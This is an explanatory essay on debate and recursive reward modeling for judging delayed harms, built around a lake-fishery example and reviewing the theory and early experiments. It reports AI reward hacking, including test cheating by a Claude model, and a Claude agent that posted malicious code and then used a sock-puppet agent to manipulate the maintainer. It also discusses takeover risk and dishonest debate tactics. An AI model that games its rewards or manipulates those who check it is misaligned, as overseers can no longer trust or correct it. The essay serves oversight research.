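# Debate and recursive reward modeling for judging long-horizon consequences

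## Why delayed effects are hard to reward or punish

Debate and recursive reward modeling are two proposals for helping people judge AI systems during training, when the work is too hard for a person to judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, in which people first train AI assistants on easier tasks, such as checking one aspect of a long piece of work. The assistants then help people evaluate a more capable system, which can help evaluate the next one. Both methods aim to improve a person's judgment at the time it is made, but many consequences arrive years later. This raises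 the question of whether either method can train a system to avoid a harm that nobody will see until long after training has ended.

### Learning from human judgments

A programmer can write down what counts as winning a game of Go. Nobody has managed to write down what counts as a helpful answer or a sensible fisheries policy, although people can often recognise one when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of that ability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to video games and simulated robots, with three processes running side by side:

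1. The AI system acts, and its actions produce a stretch of behaviour.
2. A person watches two short clips of that behaviour and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts until it predicts the person's choices.

The reward model then scores whatever the system does next. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

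The reward model turns choices into scores with a simple formula. Write R(A) for the total score of clip A and R(B) for that of clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is chosen, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

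The reward model saves human time, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of practice and no one can watch all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. They compared clips lasting one to two seconds, and hired raters took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were made in under an hour. The researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward for backflips by hand.

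Language models go through similar steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe: start with a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences between answers, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against its scores. RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. For example, it can run tests on a piece of code and report within seconds whether they passed. This is near-term verification, which means checking a result against the facts soon enough to use the finding in training. Preference training covers much of what no program can check. Lambert writes that the reward in those cases is "at best a proxy objective", a measurable quantity that stands in for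 what people want.

### The lake

Leike and colleagues list outcomes with delayed effects among those that people struggle to evaluate, giving the example of the "introduction of a new gene into an existing ecosystem". Suppose a fisheries agency asks an AI system for plans to revive a lake. One plan releases a gene-altered fish that grows faster than the native kind, and another restocks the lake with ordinary fish. In year one the altered fish raise the catch by a third, while restocking would have raised it by a twentieth. But the altered fish also eat more of the tiny animals that keep algae in check, and the loss is too small to notice in any single year. In year fifteen algae choke the lake and the fishery collapses.

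During training, the judge reads both plans and prefers the gene-altered fish for the larger catch. A trainer who waits a year and counts the fish will reach the same verdict. The reward model learns to score such plans highly, and reinforcement learning makes the system propose more of them. The lake fails fourteen years after the training run, by which time the agency has replaced the system several times.

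Delayed harms are hard to punish because they begin after the clip being judged has ended. Discounting is not the cause, since the 2017 formula adds up the rewards across a clip without discounting later ones. A harm in the last frame counts as much as one in the first.

People are often bad at working out which of many actions caused a result. Leike and colleagues point out that reward modeling spares them this work, because the person only evaluates outcomes and reinforcement learning traces them back to actions. This depends on their assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. When the outcome that matters is years away, reward modeling loses this advantage because the person has nothing to evaluate yet.

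*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers waiting for the outcome in economic policy, where a person could judge a decision by several years of growth, and finds such feedback "very slow to learn from". It places long-term prediction and the design of a transit system among the tasks beyond human judgment. Waiting also produces little data. Fifteen years on one lake yields one comparison, and the simulated robots of 2017 needed about 700 to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on simple movements. An agency could collect comparisons faster by trying the plan on hundreds of lakes at once, but this would ruin hundreds of lakes. Leike and colleagues make the general point that when an outcome is too harmful to allow even once, a system has to learn about it without reaching it.

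The remaining option is to predict the harm. A judge who suspects that the altered fish will upset the lake can give the plan a lower score today, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Training can therefore punish a late harm, but only if someone foresees it, because the penalty depends on the judge's forecast rather than on what happens to the lake. As plans with foreseen harms become rare, those with harms the judge overlooks keep their high scores, and they make up a larger share of the remaining plans the harder training pushes for score. This can happen even if no one designed the system to deceive.

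Delay is only one reason a judge may overlook a harm. A judge without training in genetics may miss a flaw in the genetic design that a geneticist would notice. A judge with only one afternoon may miss a warning written in ordinary language on page 2,900 of the survey data. Hiring a geneticist would solve the first problem, and a month of reading or software that searches the survey would solve the second. Neither remedy reveals damage that has not happened yet. An ecologist will probably forecast the lake's future better than a layperson, but nobody can check the forecast in advance, and two ecologists who disagree cannot settle the matter until the effects on the lake appear. In practice, these causes mix, since a harm fifteen years away may also leave technical traces today. Expertise then helps only with the part of the harm that those traces reveal.

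### Proxies and reward hacking

The year-one catch is a proxy for a healthy fishery. Under ordinary management the two go together, so an agency might reasonably use the catch to measure the fishery's health. Strong optimisation can break this correlation, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for bleach consumption, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. If the reward instead depends on seeing no mess, the robot can shut off its cameras. Both are cases of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how the trainers assign it instead of doing the task as intended.

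Real systems do this too. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new system against it. The score from the reward model rose while the true game score fell sharply. Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen a milder version in Pong, where a system trained only on early feedback sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless volleys. More recent models do this in subtler ways. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

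The usual fix is to have raters keep comparing clips throughout training. They see the endless volleys and mark them down, and the reward model improves. This works because the failure is visible on the screen during training. It would not help with the lake plan, because a rater who watches all of year one sees a good catch.

Amodei and colleagues also gave an early account of scalable oversight, a term that now covers methods for giving accurate feedback on work that people cannot evaluate unaided. They focused on evaluations that are too expensive to repeat often. The true objective for the robot might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, and trainers who cannot do this for every attempt fall back on whether any dirt is visible. A few hours of inspection come close to the truth for an office, but even the most careful inspection of the lake in year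 one is still a proxy.

### What measurable goals push aside

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 experiments and of the debate proposal, extended this worry from a single system to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his opening example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no feedback on which conversations helped. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it gives people great power to achieve "any goal that can be easily measured over short time periods" and much less power to achieve other goals.

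Christiano expects people to harness that power by choosing proxies for what they care about. Profit serves as a proxy for the value a company delivers, until the best remaining ways to raise profit are manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces try to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, and end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. For a while, people notice these problems and patch the measures. As the system grows more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, and society hands it over to more trial and error, aimed at some other measurable target. There may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because many people really will be getting richer. An agency that rewards its AI system for each year's catch is a small example of this problem, and its reports would look excellent for fourteen years.

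The essay describes a scenario and presents no data, and Christiano says that none of its concerns are new. He also grants that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, which societies have long lived with. He argues that the difference is scale, because machine learning can search far more strategies than any lobbyist, while human deliberation does not speed up to match. Experiments so far support the short-term part of the scenario, in which systems exploit the measures they are trained to optimize. They provide little evidence about the slow erosion of institutions, which would take years to observe.

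Christiano now worries about a shorter timescale. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards a high score rather than real help. In Christiano's example, from a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. It then set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to persuade the human maintainer that the change was reasonable. This is strong evidence that an AI system will try to manipulate the person who checks its work. It is weaker evidence about delayed harm, because investigators could see what had happened soon afterwards.

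When trial and error cannot reach a goal, the alternative in Christiano's essay is for people to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well, which is the reason to help judges. An ecologist's warning about algae changes the reward only if the judge hears it, understands it and can tell it from a false alarm. Debate and recursive reward modeling aim to meet these conditions with AI systems in the ecologist's place. Neither method is established practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. According to the interview summary in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence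 under control.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, one of the inventors of debate, give a more specific reason for doubt. They consider AI systems that do safety research, where people may discover that a system was wrongly judged safe only after deploying it. In most sciences, later results expose bad judgment. Physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905 led them to abandon it. Where no such test can be run safely, training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Debate and recursive reward modeling may not solve this, they argue, because neither has a good way to combine evidence that shares a source. For example, three AI assistants might each forecast that a lake will be healthy in year fifteen. If all three learned ecology from the same papers, their agreement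 may be little better evidence than a single forecast, and the judge has no past examples of collapsed lakes to help decide how much to discount it.

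## The rules of debate and the case that truth should win

A judge who cannot assess a plan alone may still be able to tell which of two critics has the better argument. Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version of debate as a game for answering questions:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
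4. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows written instructions, for example to choose the debater who said the "most useful true thing". The question can also be what to do next, in which case the debate has to cover why one action is better than another.

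### Alaska or Bali

In the paper's example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska. The judge can't tell whether a better place exists. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of the passport and now favours Alaska again. Bob then points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

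The debate does not end just because the judge is confident. A judge who stopped after Bob's first answer would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped a turn later would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service.

Alice cannot switch answers either. If she had abandoned Alaska for Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The rule makes sense, though it would be strange in ordinary conversation, where people learn from each other, because Irving and colleagues are interested in debaters at the end of training, when both already use the best arguments they can find. At that point, Alice's best plan is to open with an answer that no reply can beat. If the judge can rank any two destinations, an opening answer and one reply are enough to find the best place in the world, since Bob can beat any worse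 choice by naming a better one.

### How one line of argument can stand for many

A complete case for a holiday in Bali would cover the beaches, the weather in February, the price of flights, and every possible reply on each point. These arguments form a tree, with each statement branching into every possible reply. The tree is far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on every way the game could continue, but one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. An amateur who can't assess the moves can still count the score at the end.

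The path is informative because an opponent chose it to do as much damage as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explains this using an answer that rests on several supporting claims and is reliable if all of them are true. A strong opponent attacks the claim most likely to be false, so if that attack fails, the judge has reason to trust the rest. The opponent needs only one real flaw, and Irving gives the example of a 300-page book with a malicious argument buried in the middle, which an opponent can defeat by pointing to the passage. Similarly, a critic of the lake plan could ignore most of the document and point to the line about the tiny animals that eat algae.

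This reasoning depends on the opponent's strength. Irving gives the case of a debater who claims that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. The opponent wins immediately by pointing to the swan, but if it can't find the swan, it loses and the judge accepts a false claim. A failed attack is therefore good evidence for a claim only if the opponent would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

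After training, users do not have to run the debate. Training has rewarded opening answers that survive attack, so a well-trained debater's first statement should already be the answer it can best defend, and the user can stop after step 2. This option takes the least effort, but it relies entirely on the training having worked. For important questions, Irving suggests simulating perhaps a thousand debates, judged by a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, or having the user judge a few debates to learn the reasons behind an answer. A model of the judge would also save human time during training, much as a reward model does. Irving worries that if judging turns out to be as hard as debating, developers would need a trustworthy judge as capable as the debaters before they could start.

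### The truth advantage

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This advantage for truth depends on the judge, because a refutation does not help the honest debater if the judge cannot follow it. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds as an empirical question, whose answer may differ between settings.

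The Future of Life Institute interview gives an example of why the claim might be true. Two experts debate whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, before a judge who does not know the field. A liar who misstates a definition loses as soon as the opponent points to an encyclopedia. A more careful liar says that a suitable quantum algorithm exists, and the honest expert asks to see it. The liar then has to invent one, and the honest expert can attack each invented detail, perhaps down to a line of algebra that the judge can check. The honest expert does not have this problem because true details are already consistent with each other.

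Even if the central claim holds, the 2018 proposal also needs training to produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that training can come close to an equilibrium and stay there. They note that this could fail if both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, has worked very well in Go, but no theory guarantees that it will settle into an equilibrium in debate.

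The remaining hope is that debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures. If they are less capable, developers may prefer the less safe systems. Debate training uses more computation than training a system to answer directly, and it needs human judgments. Irving and colleagues argue that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so the extra work may improve the answers. They add that people may not want answers that nobody can explain.

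Later theory has made progress on the first of these hopes. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) changed the rules and proved that honesty is then the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Their proof covers problems that can be split into parts so that a few small errors do not overturn the answer. It does not show whether training would find the honest strategy.

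### Ignorance and deception

Because one debater must win, both might give confident answers to questions that nobody can settle. To prevent this, Irving and colleagues would instruct judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that clearly outweighs any advantage of Alaska. Claims of ignorance are easier to test in board games. If Alice says that a game will run too long for a 100-move debate to settle it, the two can play up to 100 moves while she tries to hold out, and Bob refutes her if he wins within that limit.

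The judge has to strike a balance in how much it rewards admitting ignorance. If admitting ignorance always wins, debate is useless, but everyone will notice. If it is rewarded too little, a debater may give a confident answer where it should have admitted ignorance, and this is harder to detect because the opponent may be unable to show it. For the lake, the honest answer might be that no one can yet tell what the altered fish will do by year fifteen, which would be useful to an agency that can restock with ordinary fish in the meantime. In the 2019 interview, Irving acknowledges that this approach assumes some decisions can safely be made slowly, unlike steering a car that has no brakes.

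Irving and colleagues argue that training AI systems to win debates need not train them to deceive, because no debater is forced to lie. Unlike lawyers, who have to defend their clients, or competitive debaters, who often have to argue an assigned side, the AI systems choose their own answers. Both may choose the true answer and compete to explain it better or to catch details the other missed. The judge can also penalize a statement once the opponent has shown it to be misleading.

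Debaters are free to be honest, but that does not mean they will be rewarded for it. A debater still gets the full reward for a lie that the judge believes, so this answer depends on the truth advantage, which a judge's biases could weaken. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would require a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and nobody has one. Irving and colleagues keep the game zero-sum because debaters who were both rewarded this way could collude on a consistent set of lies.

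### From quick answers to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues support their optimism with an analogy to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple computer program, H, which must run in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This rules out a method whose work doubles with each extra symbol, which quickly becomes impractical as questions get longer.

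If H has to answer questions alone, it can handle the problems in the class called P. If someone shows H a proposed solution and H only has to check it, it can handle the larger class NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post on the subject, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But a judge with a list of 300 names need only look up 44,850 pairs. In symbols, the answer to an NP question q is yes when

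∃x H(q, x) = 1,

which means that there is some x, here the list of names, that H accepts. Whether NP is really larger than P remains the most famous open question in the field.

Now suppose Alice claims that the largest such group has exactly 300 members. Her list shows that a group of 300 exists, but it can't show that no group of 301 does. An opponent can help with this. Alice presents her list, Bob tries to produce a larger group, and H checks both. Alice is right when

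∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, when she has a statement x that wins against every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and more turns may allow the same simple judge to settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer takes. Computer scientists strongly suspect that PSPACE is much larger than P, although no one has proved it.

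Under the 2018 paper's theorem, often shortened to DEBATE = PSPACE, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1981 work by Chandra and co-authors. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes predicting a simulated process over an enormous number of steps, where debaters can find an error by repeatedly halving the time in dispute.

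### Counting primes

Counting prime numbers is a simpler example of the halving. There are six primes from 0 to 15: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. Because seven is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

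| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. If Alice had said six at the start and split her totals truthfully, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

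There are more than 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, and the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would take something like a quadrillion steps. The debate would take about 100 halvings of the range, and the judge would only add, subtract and test a single number. The debate depends on the judge being able to do that last test on the spot. A dispute over the lake might narrow in the same way to how much algae will grow in year twelve, but the judge would have no measurement to check.

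### What the theorem assumes

Optimal play is a demanding assumption. To challenge the right half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, which the judge cannot work out. The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong an assumption. Debaters with realistic limits may face obfuscated arguments, false arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The theorem's judge is limited but never makes a mistake, and the mathematician may choose a judge to suit the problem. The question must also have a definite answer that the judge's rules determine, as "How many primes are there below a million?" does. A question such as "Is this a sensible fisheries policy?" may not have one.

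For such reasons, Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect trainable AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude more modestly that a weak judge need not limit what training can achieve. In principle, the limits could instead come from the models and from people's ability to train them.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE does not guarantee that debaters will find a winning strategy in training, even if one exists. The theorem assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas real debaters have to learn this from verdicts. In one example that they constructed, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately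 many mistakes. For some problems that cooperating debaters could learn with d mistakes if every verdict were correct, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the best methods can keep the number much closer to k. These are worst-case results about simple mathematical games, so they do not show how often language models would fail.

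### How much the judge has to read

Even a perfect judge would be of little use if each debate took too long to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate a judge needs to read. They defined Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For a question n bits long, they proved that a constant multiple of log n bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE. They also proved that every problem a judge can decide by inspecting that few bits belongs to a slightly broader version of PSPACE, which allows some fixed advice for each question length.

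The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out a calculation as a series of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Bob either accepts it or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message and checks only that gate, using the output and two inputs that Alice wrote for it. With s gates, naming one takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in all. For harder problems, the debaters first hold a full debate. Alice then writes out the calculation that the judge would have used to pick the winner, and Bob looks for an error in it.

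Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits would need only around 20 queries. This figure is best read as a rough guide, because the bound depends on the length of the calculation that the judge would otherwise perform. The judge would need to read only 23 bits for a calculation of a million gates, and 43 for one of a trillion.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved an older result of this kind in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). They imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few random sound bites of a candidates' debate. They proved that if the debaters use the right format, a judge can decide any PSPACE problem, with a small chance of error, by reading a constant number of bits from randomly chosen passages. Their count leaves out the bits of the question, which the judge may read in full,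 while the 2026 count includes them.

These results are relevant to a judge with one afternoon and thousands of pages of survey data, since an opponent could direct the judge to the page that matters. But human judgment involves much more than reading a bit or mechanically checking a gate. Deciding whether one sentence about algae follows from another may require an ecologist. The 2026 proofs also give the debaters unlimited power again and allow transcripts far longer than anyone could read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would suffice if the debaters were limited, or if the judge were something like a language model whose workings the debaters cannot inspect. They also have not yet tested whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

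## OpenAI's first experiments with images and human debaters

In 2018, Irving and colleagues at OpenAI ran a first test of whether telling the truth gives a debater an advantage. Language models of the time could not hold a sensible debate, so the experiment used pixels instead of arguments. Two debaters saw a picture that the judge couldn't see, and they took turns revealing single pixels of it.

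### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six pixels and 48.2% when given four. Irving and colleagues then stopped training the judge, because training it alongside the debaters would have meant giving it the right answers during play, and debate is meant for cases where nobody has them.

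Each game had four steps:

1. Both debaters see the digit. The experimenters have made one of them honest and the other a liar.
2. The honest debater names the true digit, and the liar names a false one.
3. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to a total of six (or four).
4. The judge scores how well the pixels fit each of the two named digits, and the higher score wins.

The debaters can't fake pixels, so the liar can only choose misleading ones. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater responds with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

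A search program, not a trained network, chose the debaters' moves. Before each move, it played out 10,000 possible continuations and checked how the judge would rule at the end. For every image, the program played separate games for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any lie succeeded. Because the search is partly random, one of the nine lies might succeed by luck, so the researchers averaged three games for each lie. Without this averaging, the honest debater's win rates were slightly lower, at 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

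| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the version without commitment, the liar names no digit in advance. The judge picks the best fit among all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The liar can therefore wait and favor whichever false digit the pixels already resemble. If the honest debater reveals a pixel that rules out a 6, the liar can start revealing pixels that suggest an 8. A committed liar cannot switch, so the honest debater can use every pixel to refute one known lie. Commitment also meant that Alice could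 not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the holiday debate.

The best-known result, a rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge of a committed debate chooses between two digits while a judge working alone chooses among ten. The uncommitted games give a fairer comparison, because the judge there also chooses among all ten. In those games, the average gain was 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. When the honest debater moved first with four pixels, the gain was less than three points.

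Moving second helps because the second debater can respond to what the first has shown. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proves that the second debater has the same advantage in a mathematical model inspired by the pixel game. In this model, the debaters reveal true facts one at a time to a judge who draws the correct inference from each. The true answer is certain to win if there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, because the honest debater can then reveal them all. In a shorter debate, a selective choice of true facts can lead even this ideal judge to the wrong answer.

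When the judge saw random pixels, its errors had no obvious pattern. Successful lies, however, clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black gap where an 8 would have a line, but the honest debater could not show the gap because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels.

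Irving and colleagues suggest that honesty did well because a picture usually contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Because the experimenters assigned the roles, the experiment showed which role a debater should prefer before this judge, not that training produces honesty. Even with commitment and six pixels, some lie won on about one image in nine, and training a system only to win would reward it for learning which images those were.

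### Cat or dog

To test debate in language, Irving and colleagues built a website where people play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They can tell the judge anything, true or false, and draw rectangles to show where they mean, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per debate. The researchers recommend choosing at random who has to lie, since both debaters might otherwise tell the truth out of habit.

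Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that there is an eye, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and points out that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why there is no green there. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

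Each debater can reveal only one pixel, but can establish many facts without revealing any, as long as the opponent could expose a false claim. If Alice says that a spot is green and it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take the colour as agreed.

The honest debater usually won when people at OpenAI played, but these games were informal, and Irving and colleagues left a proper experiment for later. The liars were also at a disadvantage because it takes a person effort to invent a detailed and consistent lie, so the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A person describing a real cat would easily beat a person inventing a dog, though an AI system might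 invent the dog just as fast.

### Why use people at all

Irving and Askell nevertheless argued for more experiments of this kind. AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, but researchers could still test whether people can judge a debate by using human experts as the debaters. Designers of computer interfaces have long run similar tests, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet. Findings about judges should also stay useful, because training methods will change much faster than people do.

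Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies whatever abilities and biases the judge already has. If a judge is prejudiced, debaters will learn to point out the prejudice when the judge is willing to drop it, and to confirm it when the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed. Debate might then work for judges above some level of ability and make matters worse for those below it. They call this only an intuition, but if it is right, someone has to measure whether people are above that level.

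A useful test needs a question whose answer the experimenters know but the judge doesn't, and a plausible false answer. The judge must be able to check some facts, but not to identify the liar from tone of voice or a long pause. The debaters must also be skilled, because honesty might beat unpractised liars and still lose to practised ones, and experts in a subject have usually had little practice at lying about it. Irving and Askell suggest that a result in which honesty loses might therefore be more credible than one in which it wins.

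OpenAI researchers tried a few debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson who sat through the whole debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. That judge and several others who read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell say the transcript is an illustration, not real data.

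### Physics puzzles and slippery debaters

OpenAI began a longer series of human debates in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes these debates and compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. If some set of rules made the physicist answer well, similar rules might work for an AI system that knows more than its judge.

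The questions came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need more understanding than calculation. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means the rules allowed.

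At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, but the workers rushed. The team then found intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

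Barnes and colleagues set aside statistical comparisons for the time being. They aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes' reading, and mostly debated among themselves, changing the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. They do not report how many debates they held or how often the honest debater won. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The debates are good evidence of how a dishonest debater can win, but they cannot show how often that would happen.

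Dishonest debaters won by keeping the argument from settling on its weak point. They ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also set up the problem misleadingly, so that every individual claim was true but the conclusion was wrong.

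Barnes told Filan that more careful reading would not have solved the judges' problem. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot know which accusation to look into. The debaters do know, so the new rules were meant to use their knowledge.

Under these rules, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can frame the problem before the other has spoken. Each supports an answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters total, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is only about one of the challenged objections, and the rounds continue until they reach a narrow dispute that decides the debate. The procedure resembles the debate about counting primes, with claims in place of ranges. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

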